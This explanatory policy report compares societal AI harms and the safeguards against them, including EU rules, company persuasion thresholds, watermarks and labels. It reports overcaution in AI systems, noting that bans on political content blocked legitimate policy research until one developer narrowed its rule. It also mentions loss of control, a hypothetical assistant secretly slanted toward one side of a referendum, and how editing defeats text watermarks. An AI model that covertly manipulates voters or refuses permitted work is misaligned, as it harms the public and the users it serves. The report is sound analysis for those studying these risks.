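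4. After three years, about 1,300 people are in the queue and a new claimant waits more than a month. Some of them stop trusting the office, with good reason.
5. People who trust the government less pay 1% less tax. The office loses another 12 decisions a month, and the backlog grows a third faster.

The government could stop this at the start by raising the tax on profits from 15% to about 16.4%, which would restore the lost revenue. Whether the harms reinforce one another therefore depends on politics as well as technology.

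Nobody has measured a complete chain of this kind. Total employment has barely moved, so there is no large AI-driven loss of tax revenue whose effects could be traced. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If each of the four steps after the job losses has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. But harms can combine in many ways. With 20 independent chains at the same odds, the chance that at least one is completed is about 72%.

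### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Accumulative risk can be severe without threatening civilisation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that it can also be existential, meaning that it could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She contrasts an accumulative catastrophe with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity.

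She assumes that many AI systems each disrupt part of society. She argues that these disruptions spread through links between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another. Society then becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack triggers the collapse, and job losses and distrust prevent a recovery.

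The premise about self-correction carries most of the weight, and a simple model shows why. Suppose new harm adds the same amount of damage each year and society repairs a fixed share of the total. The damage then settles at:

long-run damage = new damage per year ÷ share repaired per year

If AI does two units of new damage a year and society repairs half the total each year, the damage settles at four units. If society repairs only a tenth, the damage settles at 20. A society that collapses at 15 units would survive only in the first case. Measuring only new harm would miss this difference, because AI does the same amount of new damage in both cases.

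Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but most economies recovered, so it only weakly supports the claim that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many small disruptions, and answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible, but she leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out, so an assessor can't yet use the theory to judge how close a society is to one.

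### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human control that requires neither an attack nor AI systems that seek power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human labour and thought.
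3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may permanently lose the ability to command resources, and eventually even to feed themselves.

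Kulveit and colleagues' most original claim is that societies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives those people leverage even where elections are a sham. The paper cites "rentier states" as evidence, since they live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may matter more than where a government's money comes from.

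Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. In the benefits example, the higher tax on profits restores the government's revenue, but the share that comes from taxes on pay falls from 67% to 60%. If this happened often enough, the state would no longer depend on its citizens, although they would still depend on it. To detect such a shift, they suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

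*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption about how well societal systems serve people. If these systems serve people less well than assumed, the feedback that is supposed to correct them may already be too weak to support the remedies. The danger would then be more urgent, but AI would be responsible for less of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Strikes, elections and new laws could slow or reverse the process. This is a strong criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and expect companies and states that hold out against AI to lose to those that adopt it. That may be true of competing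 insurers, but it is much less certain for a government that can change the rules for all of them.

Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The fall in computer science enrolment is a mild example of people acting on what they expect AI to do.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. After a capable model is invented, companies have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity brought little measured gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to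 redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

Slow change gives institutions time to respond. For example, after automated trading contributed to the stock market crash of May 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor call for "resilience", the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. In the model above, greater resilience means that society repairs a larger share of the damage each year.

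They write that job losses, eroded trust and a weaker press matter far more than scenarios of AI takeover if AI is normal technology, because these harms come from people and companies using AI for their own ends. They expect these harms to be extremely serious but probably not existential. In a later post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms.

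The argument from slow diffusion applies better to some harms than to others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it applies to the labour market and not to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Neither does a propagandist, or a tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a lawsuit. Self-represented cases surged in US federal courts without any court having to adopt AI.

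Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the US federal government as poor at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. Their case for working institutions is therefore partly a recommendation rather than a description. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will diffuse slowly.

The evidence bears on different premises:

| Premise | Evidence so far | Whom it supports |
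|---|---|---|
| AI removes the economy's need for human labour | Young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but total employment has barely moved | Narayanan and Kapoor, for now |
| Adoption takes decades | The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% to 43% in two years, but a firm counts even if it uses AI very little | Unclear |
| States serve people partly because they need their work and taxes | Rentier states, with exceptions such as Norway | Kulveit and colleagues, weakly |
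| Harms in different areas amplify one another | Plausible mechanisms, but no complete chain that anyone has measured | Nobody yet |
| Institutions repair damage faster than it accumulates | Employers on Freelancer.com coped with AI-written applications, while federal courts have few ways to shed cases | Depends on the institution |

Low unemployment in 2026 is good evidence against rapid displacement of workers, but it is little help in predicting whether a state would still serve citizens whose work it no longer needed, because no modern society has been in that position.

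### Likelihood, impact and expert opinion

Even if the four harms didn't interact, an assessor would still have to compare lost wages with lost votes. National risk registers, such as Britain's, place each danger on a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. This makes floods and pandemics easy to compare, but a single square can cover very different risks. If a square includes likelihoods of 5–25% and losses of $1–10 billion, the expected loss within it ranges from $50 million to $2.5 billion. The grid is also suited to events that have a date, and a slow decline in trust may never qualify as one, however much damage it does.

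Another approach is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, the 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

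False information was among the top five risks, but its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell to 10% or less when the experts assumed practical safeguards. The estimate for inequality and unemployment, a risk outside the top five, stayed above 10%. The experts apparently thought job losses would be harder to prevent. An assessor should therefore say whether a ranking describes the risks before or after safeguards.

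The definition of catastrophe matters even more. It included over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at around $10 million or more. By that measure, a million deaths is at least 100 times worse than a $100 billion loss. Two million people losing $50,000 each in wages would reach the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and that the experts may have imagined different routes to each. The figures summarise the experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies.

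Organisers of forecasting tournaments can check people's judgment by scoring their predictions once the answers are known. This works for next year's unemployment rate but not for human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, which was the median estimate among domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, put the chance at about 0.4%.

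Questions that organisers can score may also be too narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance, which doesn't show whether AI could do a professional's job.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

Newspapers often quote the rankings in World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which came out in January. The survey behind them drew on over 1,300 respondents and covered 33 global risks. Two of them concern AI most directly:

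| Period | Misinformation and disinformation | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5th | 8th |
| Two years, to 2028 | 2nd | 30th |
| Ten years, to 2036 | 4th | 5th |

A headline that calls misinformation the world's second-biggest risk is therefore correct only for the two-year outlook. IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* reports that a year earlier, in a survey of more than 900 people, misinformation ranked first over two years. It may have dropped to second without becoming less severe, because its rank also depends on the other risks. "Geoeconomic confrontation" rose eight places to overtake it after a year of trade disputes.

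AI's rank of eighth for 2026 is not directly comparable with its ranks of 30th and fifth in the longer outlooks, because they use different measures. For 2026, respondents picked the single risk they considered most important, and 4% chose AI. The longer outlooks use severity scores, so a risk that worries a few people intensely can rank high on the first measure and low on the second. Respondents may also have counted AI under misinformation or war, as the World Economic Forum suggests. The misinformation category is not limited to AI, since it also covers falsehoods that people write themselves.

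### What the public notices

In public surveys, people tend to rank present harms above extinction. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. These findings are useful to campaigners, but they don't measure which risks are largest.

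People also can't worry about risks they don't notice. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States about realistic failures of an invented chatbot. Participants were widely aware of problems visible in its output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that began earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. A public ranking is therefore likely to place false answers above less visible harms, such as jobs that employers never advertise.

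The wording of a survey question can also change the result. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked people how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" various problems. They later realised that this question could mix up likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately. In their largest study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but rated their potential impact about the same. This difference would not have shown up in a survey that asked only what worried people.

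### Money and wellbeing

Converting all harms into money makes it possible to add them up, but the conversion may rely on an unstated assumption. Kasirzadeh illustrates expected cost with a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations. Multiplying by an average liability claim of $500,000 gives $5,000 per consultation, which assumes that every piece of incorrect advice leads to a claim. If only one in 1,000 does, the expected cost is $5. Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it, since a lawyer who loses a year's work loses more dollars than a cleaner does.

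Measures of wellbeing avoid that bias. An assessor could define one unit as one point of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, for one person for one year. If 100,000 people lose their jobs and each is 0.7 points less satisfied for two years, the loss is 140,000 units. If distrust lowers the satisfaction of 50 million people by 0.01 points each for one year, the loss is 500,000 units. The second total is larger, but the ranking then depends on a change of 0.01 points, which few surveys could reliably detect.

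### The four harms compared

This table brings together the main measurements for each harm:

| Harm | People affected | Measured effect | Reversibility | Risk AI adds | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Potentially hundreds of millions of chatbot users | Chatbots repeated over 28% of the false claims NewsGuard tested in January 2026 | Often correctable, but not after an election | Unclear; chatbots may mislead less often than web searches | Good on error rates, weak on belief and action |
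| Persuasion | Few so far, potentially every user of an assistant | About 13 points after a conversation, 1.9 points months later | Most of the effect fades | Large compared with human persuaders in experiments, unproven in elections | Strong in experiments, weak outside them |
| Job losses | Mainly young workers in exposed occupations | 19% employment shortfall in US payroll data | Slow, because lost experience can affect a career | Disputed; other causes may explain much of the gap | Fairly good on the gap, weak on its cause |
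| Strained and distrusted institutions | Anyone who needs a court, office or reliable news | 55% more self-represented federal cases | Backlogs can clear, but trust and expertise return slowly | Perhaps two-fifths of the extra cases | Good on workload, weak on trust |

The columns can't be added, so an assessor who wants a single ranking has to convert them to scores. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are illustrative judgments. The last three columns each give 60% of the weight to one criterion and 20% to each of the other two.

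| Harm | Present harm | Irreversibility | Worst case | Present harm weighted most | Irreversibility weighted most | Worst case weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Job losses | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Institutions | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Job losses rank first if present harm matters most, and failing institutions rank first if irreversibility does. Persuasion moves from last to second when the worst case has the most weight, because the owner of a popular assistant might tip a national election and then entrench the winner. Someone who thinks failing institutions could be just as disastrous would raise that risk's worst-case score to 5, which would put it first in that ranking.

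The meaning of the scores can matter more than the weights. The calculation treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. If each step means ten times as much harm, persuasion comes first under all three sets of weights, but only because of its worst case. That result would be misleading without an estimate of how likely the worst case is. The strength of the evidence should be shown as a range around the score, not counted in it, because weak evidence makes a harm uncertain rather than small. For example, if the worst-case score for persuasion could be anywhere from 2 to 5, its total in the last column runs from 1.6 to 3.4, and it could rank second or last.

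### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

A catastrophe can outrank a common harm even if it is very unlikely. Suppose AI creates a 0.1% chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10 million people. That is an expected 10,000 deaths a year, or $100 billion at $10 million per death. If AI also costs a million workers $50,000 each a year, that loss is $50 billion, so the attack ranks higher. But nobody can estimate the chance of the attack to within a factor of ten, and if it is only 0.01%, the expected loss drops to $10 billion and the job losses rank higher.

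How much AI adds to these risks depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so societies can defend themselves at those stages. They are less optimistic about cyberattacks in the near term, because schools, hospitals and power grids often lack good defences.

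The experts in the Delphi study estimated that, without new safeguards, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the highest figure among the five risks they considered most severe. However, that category includes persuasion and manipulation as well as weapons development, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop them, can outweigh every other risk in such a calculation. Spread over the century, a 3% chance of extinction equals about 3 million expected deaths a year, and even the superforecasters' lower figure gives about 400,000. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this arithmetic because there are no similar past events or precise models to derive the probability from. They are right that it gives a guess too much influence over the ranking.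 But being unable to estimate a probability well doesn't make it zero, so such a risk belongs on a separate list, with its assumptions stated, rather than at the bottom of a list of measured harms.

Separate lists can still hide a connection, because people need working institutions to deal with a catastrophe. An attack or a malfunctioning system could do more damage if citizens ignore official warnings or a regulator is years behind with its work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make this argument for treating the erosion of institutions as a safety problem in its own right. Suppose a pandemic would otherwise kill a million people, and distrust raises the death toll by a tenth. Distrust then accounts for another 100,000 deaths, but someone ranking the risks would probably attribute them to the pathogen alone.

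### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to putting existential risks on the agenda at all. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and argued for discussing actual risks instead. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the existential narrative as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

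Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk makes ordinary people care less about present harms. In three experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people from the United States and Britain to read either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

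The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if the headlines distracted them from those harms. But this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

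This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines crowd out other worries. But the participants could raise every rating at once, whereas a minister with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to address. Freire and colleagues say the experiments leave open how existential narratives affect funding, regulatory attention and agenda-setting. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

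Testing whether concern about extinction distracts institutions from present harms would require records of budgets and parliamentary time, and an estimate of how both would have been allocated without that concern. Suppose a research funder spends $8 million of its $10 million AI budget on present harms. After a wave of concern about extinction, the budget grows to $30 million, of which $12 million goes to present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, but researchers who study them have 50% more money. The concern about extinction drew money away from their work only if they would otherwise have received more than $12 million.

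## Choosing thresholds and safeguards

After ranking the risks, a minister has to decide when to act and what to do. This requires a threshold, an action to take when a measurement crosses it, an independent check of the measurement, and a review date. For example, a government could promise a benefits office ten temporary staff if the typical wait exceeds 60 days for two months in a row. The national auditor would publish the waiting times, because the office has an interest in the result, and parliament would review the rule after a year.

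The right threshold depends partly on how well the action works:

lowest probability worth acting on = cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it would prevent

If a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent half of a $400 million loss, it is worth paying for when the loss is more than 10% likely. If it would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the probability has to exceed 50%.

### Why diffuse harms are harder to limit

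Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and withhold it if it does. Nobody can test a model for job losses this way, because job losses depend on what thousands of employers do with many models. If one developer withheld its model, employers could use another.

Under a recital in the EU AI Act, thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. Such thresholds are difficult to set even for persuasion, which researchers can measure in experiments. For example, a company might decide not to release any model that moves opinions by more than 10 points. In the study of expert persuaders, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation but only 1.9 points months later, so whether the same models passed would depend on when researchers measured the effect.

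Measurement error can also make it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. In the US payroll data, the gap in employment growth for young workers was 8 points after all the adjustments, plus or minus 11 points. If the government had promised to act once the gap exceeded 5 points, its statisticians couldn't have said whether it had. One way around this is to take cheap, reversible actions, such as surveying employers, when evidence is weak, and to save expensive ones until several independent measures agree.

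*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment where effects build up slowly. This division is sensible, but monitoring without a threshold can become a way to put off a decision. Many governments also have limited means of monitoring. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

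Some actions are justified without proof that AI caused the harm. Temporary staff will clear a backlog whether chatbots or a recession created it, so the decision to hire them can depend on waiting times alone. Restricting models helps only if they are causing the harm, so it requires stronger evidence about the cause.

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, contains all the elements of a decision:

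- **Threshold:** the company defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached.
- **Action:** it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin.
- **Check:** qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company can't find any evaluators.
- **Review:** the company reassesses its framework at least every 12 months.

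The company writes its own tiers, so the arrangement depends on a regulator that can tell a strict tier from a lenient one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission would gain the power on 2 August 2026 to demand access to models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

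Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released something riskier. At a July meeting with signatories, the Commission's AI Office also said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An assistant secretly instructed to favour one side in a referendum would fit this definition, but a chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline by mistake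 would not.

The Code gives false content and economic security as examples for companies to consider when they draw up their own lists of further risks. A company can leave either out if it decides the risk isn't systemic. Democratic processes are another example, but the Code also names them under harmful manipulation, as something that persuasive models could undermine. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the Code for treating threats to democracy in abstract terms, and for mentioning them only under harmful manipulation. The second criticism is inaccurate because the list of examples also includes democratic processes. The first is fair, because a signatory could study persuasion in general without ever testing whether its chatbot tells people where to vote.

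### Other European rules, and the gap for jobs

The EU AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, whichever model they use. The ban covers systems that materially distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which, according to a recital, includes harm that accumulates over time. The ban could in principle cover a slanted assistant. But if the slant moves a vote by one percentage point, as in the covert experiment on basic income, a regulator would struggle to show that it significantly harmed anyone in particular.

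Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reports that companies in the EU that create or use AI-generated content have had to label it clearly since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its guidelines on these duties only 13 days earlier, according to the dates in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add watermarks. AI-written text on matters of public interest must be disclosed unless a person has reviewed it and a publisher takes responsibility for it. This exception protects ordinary editing, but propagandists can also claim it by saying that an editor reviewed their text.

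The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, deals with how content spreads. It covers online intermediaries of all sizes but places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, civic discourse, public health and fundamental rights. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Amendments in July extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built into these services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

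| Harm | Code of Practice | Other AI Act rules | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | An example to consider | Labels and watermarks | Covered on very large services, for instance if it affects elections or health |
| Persuasion | Required, as harmful manipulation | Ban on the most harmful manipulation | Covered where it affects elections or civic discourse |
| Job losses | "Economic security" is an example to consider | None | None |
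| Strained and distrusted institutions | Democratic processes are covered where manipulation could undermine them, and otherwise an example to consider | Rules for AI that courts and public offices use, but not for what people send them | Elections and civic discourse only |

Job losses are the clearest gap. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. These rules protect applicants from a bad CV filter, but they don't apply to an employer who stops advertising a job because a model can do it. Under the July amendments, even the rules on recruitment software won't apply until December 2027. There is a case for leaving job losses out of AI law, since unemployment insurance and tax policy can help people however they lost their jobs. But a labour ministry would then have to set the threshold, and the AI Act doesn't require it to.

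The major proposals in the US Congress at the end of 2026, none of which is law, have a similar emphasis. As the news site Transformer described them on 4 December, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The regulator could block models for their persuasive ability if it counted persuasion as a dangerous capability. Blocking models is poorly suited to preventing job losses or overloaded courts, because those harms come from many people using ordinary models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which might help someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime.

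### Company thresholds for persuasion

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary. The best-known frameworks differ in how they treat persuasion.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels of persuasion risk, and the company rated GPT-4o "medium". In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. The revised framework covered harms that are severe (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The experiments partly support this choice, because most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. Elections are an exception, because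 the result stands even if voters later change their minds. Usage rules apply only after release, so no persuasion test result would stop a launch under this framework.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. This gives the company a reason to run the tests before release. But the threshold doesn't put a number on "substantially", so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a shift of 13 points immediately after a conversation is enough.

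Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2024 policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold for persuasion because it considered the capability too poorly understood. That was a reasonable description of the evidence at the time. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold now that researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, although these experiments still don't show what happens outside paid surveys.

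The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers must suspend development or deployment of any model that crosses the red line. In July 2025, most of the models the laboratory tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none had crossed the red line. The yellow line gives a useful early warning, but 13 of the 18 models in the study had downloadable weights, so their developers can't control how people deploy them.

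A better threshold would specify the outcome, the comparison and when to measure the effect. For example, a company could commit to outside review if a model's effect on opinion, measured a month after a conversation, exceeds that of professional canvassers by more than 3 points across ten randomly chosen issues. The choice of 3 points would be a judgment, but everyone could see whether the model had exceeded the threshold.

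### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, warning labels doubled the share of people who correctly identified AI-generated videos, from 10.7% to 21.6%, but the number of people who failed to identify them fell by only 12%. At these rates, if a million people watched a labeled video, about 784,000 would still miss that it was AI-generated, compared with 893,000 without the label.

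Recognising AI content doesn't protect people from being persuaded by it either. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues labelled AI-written policy messages as the work of an AI or a human expert, or left them unlabelled. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed opinions. Viewers can still learn from a label that the event in a video never happened, so labels suit fake videos better than persuasive essays.

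Labeling some items can also make unlabeled ones look more reliable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe false headlines without them. Many campaigns in the 2026 midterms didn't disclose their use of AI, so voters who learn to look for a label may trust AI-made ads that lack one.

Watermarks are hidden patterns that software can detect. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, the model's software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. A human writer would use green words about half the time. If a 200-word letter contains 140 green words, it almost certainly came from the model, because fewer than one in ten million human-written letters would contain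 that many by chance.

Editing weakens this evidence quickly. If the sender rewrites the letter until only 120 words are green, about three in every 1,000 human-written letters would match it by chance. A court that used this cut-off on 10,000 human-written filings would wrongly flag about 30. Short texts provide even weaker evidence. A 20-word post with 14 green words has the same share of green words as the original letter, but about 6% of human-written posts would match it by chance.

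Watermarks don't have to make a model's answers worse. In a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, Google DeepMind found no detectable difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The main weakness of watermarks is that people can choose a model that doesn't use them. If 60% of AI-written letters come from models that use watermarks, and half of those marks survive editing, a checker will find only 30% of the letters. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something.

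A camera or an editing program can attach a provenance record to a file, which is a signed record of how it made or changed the file, and any tampering breaks the signature. This could help an honest broadcaster prove that a clip is genuine, which labels on fakes can't do. But platforms have to keep the record and show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real, and that was in the video's description. People with old phones, and whistleblowers who remove the record to protect themselves, would also find it harder to prove that their footage is real.

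### Refusals and limits on political use

Developers can train or instruct a model not to mislead people. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate greatly weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to make them. The evidence for these safeguards is better than the evidence for labels, because the experiments measured belief. But the safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and researchers have already trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

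Bans on political use have less evidence behind them. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages for particular groups of voters, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. The filter therefore worked often, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the requests were harmful or how many users went to another image generator.

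Such bans also restrict legitimate speech. A candidate who can't afford a speechwriter may benefit more from a chatbot than a rival with a large staff does. In September 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign and lobbying content to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, after users complained that the old rule hindered policy research and civic education. Governments face stricter limits than companies do when they restrict speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had brought the case.

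A general ban on persuasion would block useful conversations as well as harmful ones, because the same ability that lets a model promote a conspiracy theory also lets it talk people out of one or raise money for charity. If 95 of every 100 persuasive conversations are harmless or useful, a filter that blocks 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest stops four harmful conversations and nine or ten others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful ones do, so an assessor should report both numbers. Rules against deception and undisclosed sponsorship do less harm than rules against political opinions, because they leave people free to argue for what they believe.

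### Monitoring assistants and helping workers

Regular public tests could discourage a company from slanting its assistant, but only if the sample is large enough. If an auditor asked 100 questions a month and the share of answers favourable to the government rose from 50% to 60%, the change could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 varied questions a month, the same rise would be more than four times the standard error. Auditors also need accounts that resemble those of real users, since a company could give suspected testers neutral answers.

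The evidence on helping displaced workers comes mostly from older shocks. Benjamin Hyman compared Americans who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose applications for retraining and income support happened to go to more or less lenient officials. Those who received the help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. A 2012 evaluation for the US Department of Labor found instead that participants earned less than similar workers after four years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because which official handled an application had little to do with the applicant.

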